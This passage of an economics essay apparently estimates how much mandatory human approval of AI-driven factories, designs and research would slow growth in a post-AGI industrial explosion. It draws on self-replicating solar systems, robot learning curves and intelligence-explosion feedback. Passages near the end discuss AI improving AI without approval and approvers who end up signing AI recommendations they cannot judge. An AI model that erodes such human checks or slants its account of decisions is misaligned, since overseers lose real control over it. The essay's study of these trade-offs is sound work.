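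Better machines add little to growth once the wait for approval is long compared with the doubling time. With a one-month wait, doubling *g*₀ from 20 to 40 raises growth only from 9.3 to about 13. With a fixed approval time, an economy's growth rate could keep rising as its technology improved, but more and more of the improvement would be lost to waiting.

### Where doubling in weeks comes from

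The growth rate of 20 a year in the table comes from Binder's design for a solar power system that copies itself as fast as possible. Today's solar farms have to last about 25 years, and most of the material in a panel is there to make it last. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel that lasts one year pays for itself many times over. Binder therefore designs every part to be as thin and light as it can be while still working for a year.

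The panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheets farmers spread over fields, that robots would unroll and staple to the ground. It weighs about 100 grams per square meter. It absorbs light with two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material, instead of the silicon used in ordinary panels. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the metal rust, would supply power at night. Aluminum lines would carry the power 1,000 kilometers. The whole system would take about ten days to produce as much energy as was used to make it.

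Building the factories also takes energy. When Binder includes this, the energy supply can grow at a rate of up to 20 per year, which doubles it in 13 days. The time needed to process materials and build the factories lengthens the doubling time to 16 days. Most of the materials need only a day or two of physical processing, so a few extra days at each link in the supply chain for loading, transport or paperwork would take longer than the processing itself. An approval at each link would add another such delay.

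Nobody has built the system in this calculation. No company yet makes this type of perovskite cell on a large scale, and laboratories have run the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, although it would have to last a year. Binder used an AI model to help design the system and estimate how large its factories would be and how long they would take to build. World reserves of cesium, which the film contains, would run out at about 100 terawatts, a few doublings of today's power supply, though a design without cesium may be possible.

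The rate is also an upper limit for energy, not a forecast for the whole economy. Robots, vehicles and chips need longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they could hold growth back more than energy does. With factories as expensive as today's, the energy system would double in about a month. For an economy that uses only existing or older production methods, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That's a fair criticism, and it applies even more to doubling in two weeks than to doubling in a year.

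Davidson and Hadshar reach similar speeds by a different method. They start with robots that double in number about once a year and estimate how much faster the number would grow as robots became cheaper to make. Across industries, costs tend to fall by a fixed proportion each time total production doubles. Halving costs has taken about three doublings for the economy as a whole, compared with a fifth of a doubling for computer chips and ten doublings for some chemicals. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

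If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. After 15 doublings, which would take just under six years, there would be more than 30,000 times as many robots as at the start, and the next doubling would take about 11 days. Davidson and Hadshar estimated how many robots the Earth could hold and found that the doubling time could fall below a day before reaching that limit.

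Forethought's note uses animals to estimate the fastest speed that technology could allow. Fruit fly populations can double in days in ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. Flies and rats have brains and respond to their surroundings, so machines that copied themselves at similar speeds might also be able to follow instructions and build other things. The analogy shows that physics allows something fairly complex to copy itself quickly, but it leaves out the chip factories that robots would need. A reader of the note objected that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself that fast, because it first has to collect enough energy. Binder's calculation suggests that this sets a minimum copying time of between ten days and a month, which would slow the fastest robots but still let them double in weeks.

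The learning curves are weak evidence for such speeds because they come from industries that people improved over decades of growth. Nobody knows whether costs would keep falling at the same rate through 15 doublings in six years, when engineers would have far less time to learn from each generation of machines. AI might learn much faster than people did, or the easy improvements might run out. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

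### Approval of research that shortens the waits

The calculations so far estimate how waiting for approval affects growth with a given technology, but approval could also delay new technology. Waiting for approval slows growth little when experiments and construction are slow and energy payback times are long. AI research could shorten all three, but if each step of that research has to wait for a person, these limits will last longer.

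Suppose a research program can cut the time to build a factory from 12 months to three, but first needs 36 month-long rounds of experiments. If no one has to approve the rounds, the program takes three years. If a person takes a week to approve each one, it takes about eight months longer, and factories still take 12 months to build during that time.

The formula for growth with a delay gives the output lost to approval. Capital is idle for half the building time on average, which is six months with the old method and six weeks with the new one. With a *g*₀ of 0.8, the economy grows at about 0.59 a year with the old method and 0.73 with the new one. Getting the new method eight months late lowers output by about 9 percent from then on. Nobody has waited for approval to build or open a factory, so a study of delays on building sites would find no loss from approval.

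If every later improvement also arrives late, the gap keeps widening. But if one approval could cover the whole program, the delay would be a single week and would lower output by only about 0.3 percent.

Feedback between technologies makes this indirect cost more likely. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own development. It could write better AI software, where the main delay is training a leading model, which takes roughly three months. It could design better chips, which take many months to put into production and make in large numbers. Or it could use robots to build more chip factories, which takes years.

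An approval rule that barely delays chip factories directly could still keep them slow to build by delaying the AI that would have found faster ways to build them. A month of approval adds less than 3 percent to a three-year factory project, which seems to support the reply, but it adds a third to a three-month training run. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to automate the fastest kind of work first and then use the better AI to shorten the slower kinds, such as building chip factories.

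The size of this effect depends on how much software improvements contribute to further progress. Davidson and colleagues estimate that doubling the research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software about 1.2 times, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the figure is above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last even without more chips, so early delays could hold back a great deal of progress. Approval would hold back less if the figure is below 1, because software progress would then slow down unless the supply of chips grew. They think it's about as likely as not that software progress alone could keep accelerating.

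An approval rule could exempt research and require consent only when a company wanted to use the results, such as the new way of building factories. That would avoid most of the delay that approval causes indirectly. But many experiments themselves act on the physical world, and supporters of tool AI would probably be reluctant to let AI systems improve AI without approval, because that could produce systems people can't control. They may therefore most want a person to approve the research that would loosen the limits fastest.

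### How much of the loss is avoidable

The one-month wait in the growth formula is a harsh assumption, because it applies to every new machine. One approval could instead cover a design that factories copy many times. Binder's solar power system suits this unusually well, since it repeats the same film, batteries and power lines over a huge area. A person could spend months reviewing the design, and later copies would need no further wait.

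If people approved designs instead of individual machines, a new design would still arrive late, but factories could keep copying the old one in the meantime. If the old design lets the economy grow at a rate of 0.8 a year and the new one at 1.0, getting the new one a month late lowers all later output by about 1.7 percent. If the rates are 20 and 25, the same delay lowers it by about 34 percent. The loss from waiting for approval is therefore small at the speeds that present technology might allow, but not at the most speculative speeds.

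Copying an approved design exactly would also stop the learning that makes growth accelerate in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate. Costs fall with experience largely because engineers keep changing how they make things. A rule could allow changes within set limits, such as a thinner film or a hotter furnace, but a person would have to judge in advance which changes are safe without approval.

As the system makes more copies, it also copies any flaws. If the number of panels doubles every 13 days, a flaw that takes a month to appear will be in about five times as many panels by then as on the day of approval. An approver might reasonably want to see the film and its batteries last a full year before approving them, but in that year the system could have doubled more than 25 times. Faster aging tests might give an answer in weeks but could miss some flaws. Builders who didn't need approval could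 start at once and fix problems as they found them, which would be faster but could leave many defective copies.

Approval can also take place while other work continues, or before anyone orders materials. In *Generically Distributed Investments on Flexible Projects and Endogenous Growth*, Bambi, Di Girolami and colleagues (2016) show how much such timing can matter. They compare economies that differ only in when they spend money on two-year projects. After 100 years, an economy that spends most of the money late in each project is 37 percent richer than one that commits everything at the start.

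People can review a decision without causing delay only while there is enough other work to do in the meantime. Binder expects most of the factories for his solar system to take two to three weeks to build, so a month-long review would take longer than the construction. People could approve plans further ahead, but they would be judging conditions that nobody has seen yet, because in an economy that doubles every 13 days, a plan for next month covers about five times today's capacity.

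AI could also shorten the review, as it already does at some agencies. If it cut the wait from a month to a day, the fastest economy in the table would grow at 19 a year instead of 9.3. A one-day wait would also require an approver on duty at all hours and few cases in the queue, because AI can shorten the reading without making a busy approver available sooner.

As AI gets better at preparing decisions, though, the approver relies more on its account of them. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts write down how they judge work and so create the data that trains their replacements. A law requiring human approval would prevent AI from replacing the approver, but the approver could end up signing recommendations without being able to tell good ones from bad.

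Finally, people may simply prefer slower growth. Even with a one-month wait for approval, an economy that doubles about every 11 months would grow far faster than any in history, and many people might gladly give up 6 percent of its growth rate to stay in control. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that as long as people remain in charge, growth should depend on how fast they want more things. Another replied that rivalry between states has no such limit, because countries can always want more weapons. A preference for slower growth is a good reason to require approval, but approval would still slow growth.

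Whether a country could act on that preference depends partly on its rivals. Binder argues that if one country or US state keeps the robots out, another will let them in and become far richer. He also argues, in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a July 2026 podcast episode, that competition makes it hard to hold growth down. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year and only one had the one-month wait. After two years, its rival would be about 10 percent ahead. Saving less would open a much larger gap, since a country that reinvested only half its output would fall to about half its rival's size in the same time. A country worried about falling behind could therefore make up for the wait by consuming slightly less. At a growth rate of 20 a year, if a whole economy could ever reach it, the rival would be nearly 15 times as large after three months, and no change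 in saving could make up for that.
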